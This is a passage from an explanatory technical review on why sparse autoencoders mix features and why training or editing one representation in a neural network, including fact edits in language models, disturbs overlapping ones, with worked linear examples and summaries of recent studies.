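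A sparse autoencoder can also make the reverse mistake, showing two features as one even when the layer keeps them fully apart. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with two features in perpendicular directions and a sparse autoencoder with a single latent. The "child" feature could appear only with the "parent" feature, as "golden retriever" would appear only with "dog".

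Suppose the parent feature appears alone in 30% of cases and with the child feature in another 10%. If the latent points along the parent's direction, the average squared error is 0.10. Turning it about 17 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.07, so training to minimise the error produces a latent that mixes the two. The latent mixed in a negative amount of the other feature when the features tended not to appear together, and represented one feature correctly when they were independent.

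Chanin and colleagues looked for mixing in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained sparse autoencoder and continuing to train it. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent should lose that feature. They compared the change with the change expected from random directions, and also trained a copy for just as long without the extra latents. In Gemma-2-2b, a model with about 2 billion weights, wider sparse autoencoders mixed features much less, but some mixing remained at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents.

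Making a sparse autoencoder wider can cause a different problem, called absorption. For example, a latent for American cities may not activate for Detroit because Detroit has its own latent. The number of latents is therefore a poor estimate of the number of features in a layer.

A sparse autoencoder with enough latents can also mix features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created artificial activity from 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions, with an average of 11 features active at once. A sparse autoencoder that allowed 11 active latents recovered the features. One that allowed only five mixed them, but its error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 produced by the true features under the same limit, so researchers who chose the autoencoder with the lowest error at that limit would have rejected the correct one.

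Superposition makes recovery harder still. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, explains that several combinations of a few features can produce the same activity when feature directions overlap strongly. For example, if three features point right, up and diagonally between them, activity towards the upper right could come from the diagonal feature alone or from the other two together. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that guarantees of unique recovery require low overlap, and that it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders meet this condition. Correlated features are a particular concern because narrow layers and weight decay tend to place them in similar directions.

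Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, measured how much sparse autoencoders miss by testing them on synthetic activity whose true features are known. They generated the activity from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations and hierarchies. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents and scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best, using F1, which is 1 for a detector with no false alarms and no misses. The best kind of autoencoder reached about 0.88, while simple linear detectors trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

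The layer therefore contained distinctions that the sparse autoencoders did not recover. When correlations were stronger, the autoencoders generally reconstructed the activity better, but their F1 scores were slightly lower, as one would expect if they were mixing correlated features.

If a single latent in a sparse autoencoder responds to both "sofa" and "couch", researchers can train a detector on the same layer's activity, using labelled examples of the two words. If the detector can classify new examples correctly, the layer's activity contains a distinction that the sparse autoencoder did not capture. A nonlinear detector may succeed where a linear one fails, as with the two features in one dimension.

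## Why does changing one code disturb related ones?

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a neural network 17 sums that involve adding 1, and then 17 that involve adding 2. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the second, to 1% after ten, and to 0% after 15.

This effect, in which new learning suddenly wipes out old learning, is called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. It happens while a network learns, whereas features in superposition interfere with each other while a network runs. Its discoverers suggested that storing everything a network knows in a single shared set of weights both causes the forgetting and lets the network generalise.

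In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) proposed a more specific cause, the overlap between hidden-layer codes. French measured overlap by taking the smaller of the two activities at each hidden unit and averaging over the units. For example, the codes (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3. French suggested that two codes interfere in direct proportion to their overlap. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French later added that forgetting is worst when a large overlap coincides with a large error. The learning rule implies something close to both claims.

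### The effect of one training step

Take a linear network with any number of layers of weights, W₁ to W_L. Let hₗ(x) be the activity that reaches the weights Wₗ when the input is x. Then h₁(x) is the input itself, and in a network with two layers of weights h₂(x) is the code. Let Mₗ be the product of all the weights above Wₗ, or the identity matrix if there are none. A training step on x, with error e and step size λ, makes this change to each layer:

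change in Wₗ = λ Mₗᵀ e hₗ(x)ᵀ

With two layers, this is the learning rule from the start of the report.

Now give the network a different input, x′. Its activity hₗ(x′) multiplies the changed weights, so the change contributes λ Mₗᵀ e times the dot product hₗ(x)·hₗ(x′). This dot product is the overlap between the two activities at that layer. The weights above carry the contribution to the output, which multiplies it by Mₗ. Adding up the layers gives a rule that Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, prove for linear networks:

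change in the prediction for x′ ≈ λ Σₗ [hₗ(x)·hₗ(x′)] Mₗ Mₗᵀ e

The rule is exact if only one layer changes. If several layers change, it leaves out terms proportional to λ² and higher powers, which are small when the step is small.

The rule multiplies overlap by error, as French's later remark implies, but it differs from French's measure in two ways. First, its overlap is a dot product, which can be negative, so training on one input can push the prediction for another in the opposite direction. Second, overlap matters at every layer. Two inputs with perpendicular codes can still interfere if the inputs themselves overlap, because changing the first layer for one input changes the other's code.

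### Revising A

In the four-input example, suppose A and B have the code (1, 0), C and D have the code (0, 1), and the readout copies each hidden unit to the matching output. A's outcome now changes from X to Y. The network predicts (1, 0) for A and the new target is (0, 1), so the error e is (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the rule gives:

| Input | Overlap with A at the input | Overlap with A in the code | Change in prediction |
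|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2e |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.1e |
| C or D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact change for A is 0.19e, because the rule ignores the combined effect of changing both layers. The other figures are exact.

B moves half as far as A although nothing about B has changed. All of B's movement comes from the readout, since A and B have no overlap at the input. If only the first layer changed, A would move by 0.1e and B would stay where it was. Over a full course of training, the choice of layer makes a large difference. The next table gives the predictions once the network has learned A's new outcome, using very small steps:

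| Layers that train | A | B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout only | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| First layer only | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Both | (0, 1) | (0.37, 0.43) | (−0.32, 1.15) |

If only the readout trains, A and B keep the same code, so B's prediction moves with A's all the way to the wrong answer. If only the first layer trains, A's code moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the code C and D share, and B is unaffected. If both layers train, B's prediction ends up slightly closer to Y than to X. The predictions for C and D also change, though not on the first step. As A's code moves towards theirs, it begins to overlap with them, so later changes to the readout affect C and D.

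We can test whether merging is responsible by comparing this network with one that makes the same predictions but keeps A and B apart. The second network has a third hidden unit that the readout ignores, and its codes are (1, 0, 1) for A, (1, 0, −1) for B and (0, 1, 0) for both C and D. The codes of A and B have an overlap of 1 − 1 = 0, so the first step on A doesn't move B. The two networks differed only in their codes before the revision. They were equally accurate, and A and B shared an outcome in each.

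Correcting A can disturb B even when their codes are separate. If the third unit were 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, their overlap would be 0.75, and the first step would move B by 0.075e. Some change to the readout would correct A without moving B, C or D, because A's code isn't a linear combination of theirs. But gradient descent changes the readout along the whole of A's code, including the part that B shares. When A and B have merged completely, no change to the readout can correct A without also moving B.

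The overlap term seems to be positive for most pairs of inputs in language models. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) compared transformers' hidden activity on school maths problems with their hidden activity on general exam questions. Most of the activity pointed in broadly similar directions, even though the two sets shared no examples. The paper therefore suggests that overlap mainly determines how strongly one example affects another, while the errors and the weights above determine whether the effect is helpful or harmful.

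### Familiar and novel items

Under the learning rule, a layer changes only if both activity from below and error from above reach it. Bindra and Panwar use this to predict which layers change when a trained linear network meets a new item.

Their predictions assume a balanced network, meaning that WₗWₗᵀ equals Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁ for each pair of neighbouring layers. Linear networks trained from small initial weights end up approximately balanced. In the example, the smallest-weight fit is balanced, but the version with an identity readout isn't.

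The independent directions that make up the map from inputs to outputs, each with its own strength, are its modes. A mode links an input pattern to an output pattern, and the example has two, one from "A or B" to X and one from "C or D" to Y. An input is familiar if some combination of the learned input patterns can produce it, and novel if it is perpendicular to all of them. An outcome is familiar or novel in the same way, depending on whether the error lies along the learned output patterns. At the first step, the layers that change are:

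| New item | Layers that change |
|---|---|
| Familiar input, familiar outcome | All |
| Novel input, familiar outcome | First layer only |
| Familiar input, novel outcome | Readout only |
| Novel input, novel outcome | None |

Suppose the network has a fifth input, E, that it has never used. The first layer multiplies E by zero, so no activity reaches the layers above and only the first layer can change. For a new third outcome, Z, the readout weights are zero, so the error can't travel below the readout and only the readout can change. If E leads to Z, no activity reaches the first hidden layer and no error reaches the last one, so every gradient is zero even though the prediction is completely wrong.

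Many real items, including A, are mixtures of these types. A's input, (1, 0, 0, 0), is the sum of (½, ½, 0, 0) and (½, −½, 0, 0). A shares the first part with B, and this part is familiar. The second part distinguishes A from B, so it is novel to a network that has merged them. The network learns A's new outcome through both parts, but only the familiar part produces activity in the hidden layer, where it disturbs B.

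These zeros are exact only in balanced linear networks, but Bindra and Panwar found nearly the same pattern in linear networks trained from small random weights. With four layers, 99.9% of the squared gradient for a novel input with a familiar outcome was in the first layer, and 99.8% of that for a familiar input with a novel outcome was in the readout. When both the input and the outcome were novel, the gradients were less than one ten-thousandth as large as those for familiar items.

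Choosing which layer to train can't always prevent interference. If the new input is a weighted sum of old ones, a linear network can't change its prediction for the new input without changing at least one of the old predictions, no matter which layers are trained. The inputs in the example are one-hot, so none is a weighted sum of the others, which is why training only the first layer could leave the prediction for B unchanged.

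### A new input with a known outcome

Suppose E leads to X. Only the first layer changes at the first step, so A and B are unaffected. But once E has a code, the readout receives activity from E and starts to change too.

Let p be the strength of E's code along the hidden direction for X, and let a be the strength of the readout along that direction. The network's prediction of X for E is ap. With very small steps and an error ε, gradient descent changes the two strengths at these rates:

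- rate of change of p = εa
- rate of change of a = εp

Both p² and a² therefore change at the rate 2εap, so a² − p² stays constant. In the smallest-weight fit, p starts at 0 and a at about 1.19. Training ends when ap = 1, with p at about 0.72 and a at about 1.39. The codes of A and B are still 0.84 long, but the stronger readout raises their predictions from 1 to 1.17. C and D don't use this part of the readout, so their predictions stay the same.

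Bindra and Panwar proved the general version for a balanced linear network with L layers of weights. If aₗ is the strength of any layer above the first along the mode for the known outcome, and s is the strength of that mode before the new learning, then

aₗ² − p² = s^(2/L)

throughout training. The new connection can't grow unless every layer above it grows as well, and older inputs with the same outcome go through those layers too. When the error is small, the squared change in an old prediction is proportional to (L − 1)² and to the fourth power of the error. Weak associations therefore cause very little disturbance, and deep networks suffer more than shallow ones.

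The disturbance comes from training all the layers together. If only the first layer trains, E's code grows to a length of about 0.84, the same as the codes of A and B. E merges with them, and the predictions for A and B don't change. An input can therefore join an existing group without affecting its members, but in this kind of network, gradient descent on all layers does affect them.

### Why other outcomes escape

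C and D were unaffected because a balanced network carries each mode through its own channel. After a suitable rotation of the hidden units, every layer has one strength per mode and no connections between modes. When the network trains on E, the activity and the error are both zero in the channel for Y. Their product is therefore zero, so the update doesn't change that channel or link it to others. The same is true at every later step.

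Bindra and Panwar proved that this protection lasts throughout training, at any step size, as long as the new item's error involves only familiar outcomes. In a simulation, training on an item that used one mode changed old items with the same mode by 0.29, measured as a squared difference. Old items that used only other modes changed by less than 4 × 10⁻²⁹, which is rounding error.

Protection is slightly imperfect when the network is slightly unbalanced. For networks of rectified linear units, Bindra and Panwar proved exact protection only under much stricter conditions. Their proof requires separate groups of hidden units for old and new inputs, with no excitatory connections between the groups.

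Even in a balanced linear network, the protection doesn't help when A's outcome changes from X to Y. The error then involves both X and Y, and the example has no other modes to protect.

### When everything is new

If both E and its outcome Z are new, gradient descent starts at a point where the gradient is zero. In practice, small leftover weights let it move away from that point, and what happens next depends on the number of layers.

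The network could learn the item without interference by building a new path from E to Z through unused hidden directions. This requires spare width in the hidden layer and new weights in all layers at once. The new output is the product of one small weight per layer, so progress is very slow at first. With L ≥ 3 layers of weights and leftover weights of size r, the time needed grows in proportion to r^−(L−2).

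Gradient descent can leave its starting point faster by using channels that already carry old items. Bindra and Panwar proved that with three or more layers of weights, every direction in which the error curves downwards from the starting point also changes at least one old prediction, whereas with two layers, some of these directions leave the old predictions unchanged. In simulations of a three-layer network, learning took 6.5 to 8.9 units of time with random leftover weights and 19.2 with a fresh path, but the faster learning altered old outputs considerably. These results, which are for linear networks, show that interference can occur even with plenty of spare width.

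### When the hidden layer is full

A layer with no spare width has no unused direction to give a new item. A linear layer with r units allows at most r independent output directions. Suppose the old outputs already use all r, and a new item needs an output perpendicular to every old one. The new item has to take one direction, which leaves only r − 1 for the old outputs.

The total squared change in the old predictions is then at least

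σ²

where σ is the strength of the weakest mode in the table of old outputs. Bindra and Panwar proved this bound for any new setting of the weights, so a better learning method can't get around it.

In the four-input example with two hidden units, both modes have a strength of √2, so teaching the network that E leads to Z changes the old outputs by a total squared amount of at least 2. For instance, the network could stop predicting X, which would change the outputs for A and B from 1 to 0, for a total squared change of 1 + 1 = 2. If three of the inputs led to X and only one to Y, Y would have the weakest mode, and the bound would be 1. When a layer is full, the old output therefore changes least if the network loses the outcome that accounts for the least of it.

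Bindra and Panwar tested the bound on a network with a bottleneck of four units and four old modes, training all the layers with Adam. The bound was 1.7995, and the interference settled at that value in all six runs. In some cases, the actual interference is higher than the bound. For example, if the new output belongs to an input the network already knows, the network must also remove that input's old output. In one such case, the bound was 4 but the lowest possible interference was 10.

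The linear bound on interference allows nonlinear layers below the bottleneck but requires the layers above it to be linear. With rectified linear units above the bottleneck, interference in one test fell to 0.0000, although the linear bound was 2.886. Old and new items can share a dimension, as two rare features do in superposition. With a single bottleneck unit, an old item can have the code 1 and a new one −1, and each activates its own rectified linear unit above. A linear network with one hidden unit could not retain the old item.

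### New digits with old labels

Most of these theorems don't apply exactly to the nonlinear networks people use in practice. Bindra and Panwar therefore tested whether limiting changes to the first layer would still protect old knowledge.

Ten networks, each with three layers of weights and tanh units, learned to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with an average accuracy of 99.2%. Each then had to learn ten new images, two for each digit from 5 to 9, using the old labels. This is roughly the case of a novel input with a familiar outcome.

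One of the training methods was predictive coding, in which every layer has its own prediction error and the network adjusts its hidden activity to reduce these errors before it changes any weights. Each error is weighted by a precision. Giving the first layer a precision of 1 and the others 500 moved nearly all the error, and over 99.99% of the squared weight change, to the first layer. In the table, the loss is the median drop in accuracy on old digits, in percentage points, and the last column gives the accuracy on unseen images of the new digits.

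| Method | Loss on old digits | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the new images | | 38.3% |
| Backpropagation, all layers | 23.8 | 59.0% |
| Backpropagation, first layer only | 0.70 | 48.0% |
| Predictive coding, mostly first layer | 0.45 | 43.0% |

The loss was only 0.45 points because of where the weights changed, not because of predictive coding itself. Ordinary backpropagation did almost as well when it trained only the first layer, while predictive coding with equal precisions lost 22.3 points. Predictive coding needed fewer weight updates than backpropagation on the first layer, about 50 instead of 290, but took more than 80 times as long because of the extra work before each update.

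The two methods that concentrated on the first layer protected old digits but improved less on new ones. They raised accuracy on unseen images of the new digits by 10 and 5 points, while training all layers raised it by about 21. All three methods learned the ten training images about equally well, so they differed in how well that learning carried over to other images.

The trade-off was even clearer after Bindra and Panwar removed most of what the new images had in common with the old ones. Predictive coding then had a median loss of zero points on the old digits, compared with 31.4 for backpropagation on all layers. But its accuracy on unseen images of the new digits was only 12.0%, worse than guessing among five labels. The network had stored ten images without learning what the digits look like. Sharing weights with old knowledge causes interference, but it also seems to help new learning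 generalize.

### Forecasting the damage

The overlap rule has a version for nonlinear networks. For small weight changes, a network's output is approximately linear in its weights, and the overlap between two inputs becomes the dot product of their gradients. An input's gradient lists how much the output for that input would change with each weight. The table of these overlaps is called the tangent kernel. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) uses it to predict how learning a second task will shift a network's answers on the first. The calculation uses only the weights from the end of the first task, so researchers can do it before training on the second.

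Bindra and Panwar made similar forecasts for each layer of two kinds of image classifier. The first was a six-layer convolutional network trained on five classes of small photographs. They taught it 20 new images at a time, changing only one layer, and measured how much its outputs changed on 1,000 photographs from the old classes. Across 305 runs, the forecasts correlated at 0.79 with the measured changes, on a logarithmic scale.

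The forecasts were better for ResNet-18, a standard classifier with 18 layers, which Bindra and Panwar divided into six stages. Excluding the readout, the correlation between the predicted and measured change in the old class probabilities was 0.94. In 60 tests with familiar outcomes, the stage with the lowest forecast was the least harmful to train in 52 and among the two least harmful in 59. However, these forecasts need examples of the old data, and Bindra and Panwar used the same 1,000 photographs to make and check them. The results therefore don't show how well a forecast from one set of old images would predict the damage to another.

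In both classifiers, learning photographs of new classes usually did the least damage when it took place in an intermediate layer rather than the first. The theory for linear networks recommends the first layer only for inputs that are perpendicular to the old ones, and these photographs weren't. In the convolutional network, the share of their activity that fell outside the usual range for old classes was hardly larger than it was for unseen photographs of the old classes.

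Artificial images that had almost no overlap with the old photographs caused much less interference, but learning them in the fourth convolutional layer still worked better than learning them in the first. Bindra and Panwar suggest that this is because a convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of an image. Two images can be perpendicular as a whole and still contain similar patches. In the artificial images, 11% of the patch content lay in directions common in old patches, so changing the first layer would also affect the old photographs.

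For new outcomes, the readout changed first, as the theory predicts, but Bindra and Panwar had ensured this by setting the readout weights for those outcomes to zero, which put all of the initial gradient on the readout. When only ResNet-18's readout trained, the relative probabilities of the old classes stayed exactly the same. When all stages trained, the earlier stages began to change once the new readout weights had grown. Among runs that finished learning, the median loss of accuracy on old classes was 18.5 points when old images were given a new outcome and 31.0 points when new images were.

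Choosing a layer by its forecast for one round of learning doesn't guarantee a good result over many rounds. Bindra and Panwar gave the convolutional network 20 sets of images in a row. Choosing the layer with the lowest forecast each time lost a median of 21.8 points on the old classes. Training all layers lost 14.2 points, and always using the fourth convolutional layer lost 10.0. Small errors in the linear approximation apparently accumulated from one set to the next.

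Overlap also predicts forgetting when language models learn new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes that a model stores each fact under a key, which is the code for the fact's subject. Training on a new fact changes the weights that store the old ones, which disturbs each old fact in proportion to the overlap between its key and the new fact's key. This account also predicts less forgetting in wider models and for facts that the model holds more confidently.

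In the study, a model learned 10,000 facts about subjects with one of four kinds of name. The more a kind of name overlapped with real subjects before training, the more the model forgot. Long random identifiers overlapped least, and with these names the model lost no more than 4 percentage points of its old knowledge even after learning a million new facts.

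## When is the disturbance worst, and what reduces it?

Interference depends on both overlap and error, and when one is large, the other is often small. A new task that closely resembles an old one overlaps with it a lot, but the network already does fairly well on the new task, so there is little error to correct. An unrelated task produces a large error but has little overlap with the old one.

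A single layer of weights is enough to show where the disturbance peaks. Suppose the layer starts from zero weights and learns to turn a code a into an output u. It then learns to turn a second code, b, into an output v. All four vectors have length 1. Let r = a·b be the similarity of the codes and c = u·v the similarity of the outputs. Then:

- squared error on b before training on it: E = 1 − 2rc + r²
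- squared change in the prediction for a: r²E

| Similarity of codes | Similarity of outputs | Starting error on b | Change for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A layer that had learned nothing would start with an error of 1. When the codes are similar but the outputs aren't, what the layer learned from the old task makes the new one harder, and learning the new task then damages the old one most. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* reports the same pattern in a more detailed linear model. Similar inputs with dissimilar readouts were catastrophic for both transfer and retention, while dissimilar inputs with similar readouts were fairly harmless.

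If the codes and the outputs are equally similar, the change for a is r²(1 − r²). This is zero for unrelated tasks and for identical ones, and it is largest when r is about 0.71. Tasks that are similar but not identical should therefore interfere most.

### Learning a second rule

In 2025, Holton and colleagues had people and neural networks learn task A, then task B, and then retested them on task A. The rule in task B was the same as in task A, slightly different or very different. When the tasks were similar, both people and networks benefited more from what they already knew, but showed more interference when they returned to task A. The networks learned the similar task faster because they reused codes from task A, but this overwrote what they had learned about task A.

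A small linear network shows how reuse can have both effects. Suppose one hidden unit carries an input a to an output u, with a strength of 1 in each layer. A second hidden unit is unused and has only tiny weights. The network then trains on a new input b, which is perpendicular to a and whose target output is v.

| Angle between u and v | Where the network learns b | Prediction for a afterwards |
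|---|---|---|
| 0° | Old hidden unit, at once | Right direction, 27% too long |
| 30° | Old hidden unit, at once | 30° off, 27% too long |
| 90° | Unused hidden unit, after a delay | Almost unchanged |

When u and v are 30° apart, the old unit already produces most of b's target output, so b quickly develops a code along that unit. The remaining error then turns the unit's readout from u to v. Because a uses the same readout, its prediction also turns by the full 30°. At 90°, the old unit produces none of b's target output, so the network can't learn b until the unused unit's tiny weights grow.

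Holton and colleagues distinguish "lumpers", who transferred more from task A to task B but had more interference, from "splitters", who transferred less but avoided interference. Networks trained in the rich regime behaved like lumpers, and those trained in the lazy regime behaved like splitters, which makes sense because lazy networks spread their inputs across nearly perpendicular directions. But similar behaviour doesn't prove that lumpers and splitters have different codes in their brains, because people might also differ in how they try to remember the two rules.

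*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* separates two ways tasks can be similar. They can depend on the same dimensions of the stimuli, and they can have the same structure. When the dimensions were perpendicular, the structure made no difference to a neural network. When they were identical, the network learned faster if the structures matched, in effect treating the two tasks as one. When the dimensions were similar but not identical, both the network and people showed interference.

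Interference can also appear while people are still learning both tasks. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues (2025) taught people a spatial task and a conceptual one. When the two tasks were mixed during training, people performed worse if the tasks had similar structures than if they had different ones.

### When the new rule needs a discarded distinction

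A harder case is a new rule that depends on a feature the old rule didn't use. Let A be a red circle, B a red square, C a blue circle and D a blue square. Training a network to sort them by colour encourages it to merge its codes for A and B, and its codes for C and D. If the rule then changes to shape, the network needs the distinction between A and B that it has discarded.

How long this takes depends on how much of the distinction is left. Suppose the weights for shape in a two-layer linear network have strength ε in both layers. Each layer's weights grow at a rate proportional to the strength of the other's, so growth is slow at first, and the delay is proportional to log(1/ε). Each tenfold reduction in ε therefore adds the same amount of time.

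Whitefield and Summerfield (2025), in *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning*, tested whether longer training on one rule makes it harder to switch to a previously irrelevant dimension. They varied how long people and networks trained before the switch. Both were less flexible after longer training, and in the networks, more compressed codes needed more reorganisation.

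Whitefield and Summerfield then trained the networks to reconstruct the input as well. This kept more dimensions in the codes and reduced the loss of flexibility. But, as in Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, having to reconstruct the input also keeps the codes for A and B apart, so less of what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

The network experiment is better evidence that compression causes inflexibility, because adding the reconstruction goal changed the codes directly. In people, longer practice could also have strengthened a habit of attending to the old dimension.

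### Separate codes for separate contexts

If a cue shows which rule applies, a network can discard different details in different contexts. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) looked for codes of this kind in networks and in people (*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*).

Their networks performed much the same task as van Rossem and Saxe's later ones, reporting a blurred spot's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Small starting weights again made the codes vary less with the irrelevant position. The relevant directions for the two contexts were perpendicular, so changing the readout along one does not affect predictions along the other.

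Networks with large starting weights learned up to ten times faster but were more fragile. Six independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the rich networks' codes, and three of those six were enough for full performance. The lazy networks needed eight of their nine directions.

The 32 people in the study decided whether to plant trees. Success depended on branch density in one context and leaf density in the other. Accuracy rose from 64% to 88% with training. Brain scans then showed activity patterns in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex that matched the perpendicular arrangement better than the alternatives. The early visual cortex mainly reflected branch density in both contexts. Recordings from two monkeys strongly supported perpendicular codes in only one of them.

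Small starting weights led to separate codes in Flesch and colleagues' study but to reuse and interference in Holton and colleagues' study. The order of training probably explains the difference. Flesch and colleagues mixed the two contexts during training, so any interference produced an error that the network could correct. When a network learns task B after task A, nothing corrects the errors that learning B introduces into task A.

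### Editing one fact in a language model

Language models meet this problem when developers update a fact. The usual editing methods treat a layer as a memory that turns a key k, the code for a fact's subject, into a value Wk that later layers use to produce the answer. To change the value by an amount e, the smallest possible change to the weights is

ΔW = e kᵀ / ‖k‖²

As a side effect, this changes the value for any other key, k′, by e × (k·k′)/‖k‖², which is again the overlap multiplied by the size of the correction. Widely used editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT apply more elaborate versions of this update.

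Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, varied the size of the correction. They arranged 2,048 made-up items in three circles, each with the items in a different random order, and trained a small transformer on facts such as "the item two places clockwise from item 5 is item 9". The codes formed rings that matched the circles, and the network could combine relations it had never seen together.

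The experimenters then used ROME to insert false facts that moved an item one to four places from its true position. The table shows the effect on facts about one of the other circles, which ROME was supposed to preserve. Distortion is the overall change in the distances between codes, divided by the original size of those distances.

| Places moved | Change in accuracy (points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
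| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering. Values above 20 mean that some codes moved much further apart rather than merging, because the distortion would be exactly 1 if every code had collapsed to the same point. Even edits that corrected the network's own mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across those edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy.

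This is strong evidence that larger corrections do more damage, but weaker evidence that the distorted rings cause the errors. A large change to the weights could both distort the codes and spoil the readout. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of causation.

They found a similar trend in Llama 3 8B, whose codes for the months form a ring. They inserted 36 false facts about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another, with answers one to three months too early. The further the answers were from the truth, the more distorted the ring became and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

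### Does the damage follow the overlap?

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, measured overlap instead. For each pair of facts, they calculated the cosine similarity of the model's codes at the last word of the subject, in the deepest of the layers thought to store facts. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output changed for the other. They did this with 1,000 pairs, three models and five editing methods.

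The rank correlation between similarity and change was between 0.70 and 0.92. It was only 0.31 to 0.69 for similarity between gradients, the measure that follows from the overlap rule for nonlinear networks. One likely reason is that these methods edit chosen layers instead of following the gradient through the whole network, so overlap in those layers matters more.

The correlations may overstate how well similarity would predict changes in practice. Baser and colleagues picked the pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to produce higher correlations than picking pairs at random. For Llama 3, they also report lower correlations, between 0.62 and 0.71, for the same layer and measure of change in their comparison of layers. And a change in the model's output doesn't necessarily make its answer wrong.

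The codes for two facts can overlap even when the facts have little to do with each other. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the code for Audrey Hepburn's place of birth had a similarity above 0.7 with the codes for 1,222 other facts in a collection of 11,427. In one large cluster of similar codes, 88% of the links connected facts about different subjects. Checking only facts about the same person would therefore miss much of the possible damage.

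### Wanted and unwanted changes

Some side effects of an edit are desirable. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of editing a model to name a different sibling for the musician Prince. The model should then change its answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded it. It should not change its answer about Prince's mother.

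Overlapping codes are a poor way to get an edit's logical consequences right, because overlap pushes related answers in the same direction as the edit, but each consequence needs its own answer. If the edit gives Prince a new sibling, the edited answer is a person's name, while the answer for the sibling's profession might be "teacher". The codes for Prince's sibling and Prince's mother may also be very similar because both questions have the same subject, even though only the sibling answer should change.

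In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change in GPT-J after edits by five methods. On average, the model gave the right new answer for 63% of the facts that should have changed, but lost 65% of those that should have stayed the same. The more similar a fact's key was to the edited one, the more often the model lost a fact it should have kept. Wanted changes were more common at moderate similarity and could become rarer when the keys were very similar but the facts needed different new answers. These are correlations across existing facts, so other differences between the facts may contribute.

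### Facts with popular answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, asked which facts are most at risk. They built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking those that mention the same person, place or thing. They then taught false facts, such as "the capital of France is Lyon", to four models with 2 to 31 billion weights. They tested the models on other facts up to five links away, all of which the models had answered correctly before the update.

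About 36% of the answers became wrong. In all four models, an answer was more likely to become wrong if many other facts shared it, even when the update was about an obscure fact.

Facts with the same answer resemble co-predicting inputs, so similar codes could explain this result. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how similar the codes were. They compared the spelling of the names in the updated and tested facts, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between similar spelling and damage. Names with very different spellings can still have similar codes, so this doesn't conflict with the results from GPT-J and Llama 3. Another possible explanation is that models sometimes guess a common answer, such as a large country, and happen to be right. A small change to the weights could easily alter such a guess.

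### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy is to keep training on some old examples while learning new ones. Any interference with the old examples then produces an error that training can correct. This requires storing the examples and training on them again, and a small sample may not represent everything the network has learned.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, tested how large the replayed sample has to be. They trained image classifiers on ten tasks in a row, replaying various fractions of the old images. For each old task, they compared the accuracy of the network's own readout with that of a new linear readout trained on the network's current codes for that task. If the new readout does well where the network's own readout fails, the codes still separate the old classes and only the network's readout has gone wrong.

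Replaying a small fraction of the old images kept the classes separable, but the network's own readout still made many errors. The gap between separability and readout accuracy closed only when nearly all the old images were available for replay.

Neural collapse helps explain why. When there are only a few stored images per class, training pulls their codes together especially tightly, while the codes of the other images in the class remain spread out. Suppose the stored images of cats all have the code (1, 0) and those of dogs (−1, 0). A readout that answers "cat" when the first number is positive gets all of them right, and so does one that answers "cat" when the first number is larger than the second, so we can't tell from these images which readout is better. But if another cat has the code (1, 2), the second readout calls it a dog.

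Without replay, the codes of old classes drift out of the directions that the readout uses. According to the theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues, weight decay then gradually erases the part that remains. With the learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001 used in one of their experiments, the average code of an old class would shrink to about 37% of its length after 100,000 steps. Any amount of replay prevents the classes from becoming completely inseparable. Pretrained networks kept their old classes almost fully separable even with very little replay.

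Language models may also keep facts that their answers no longer show. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that switching off a small set of weights, chosen using only a few edits, restored the original answers for other edited facts.

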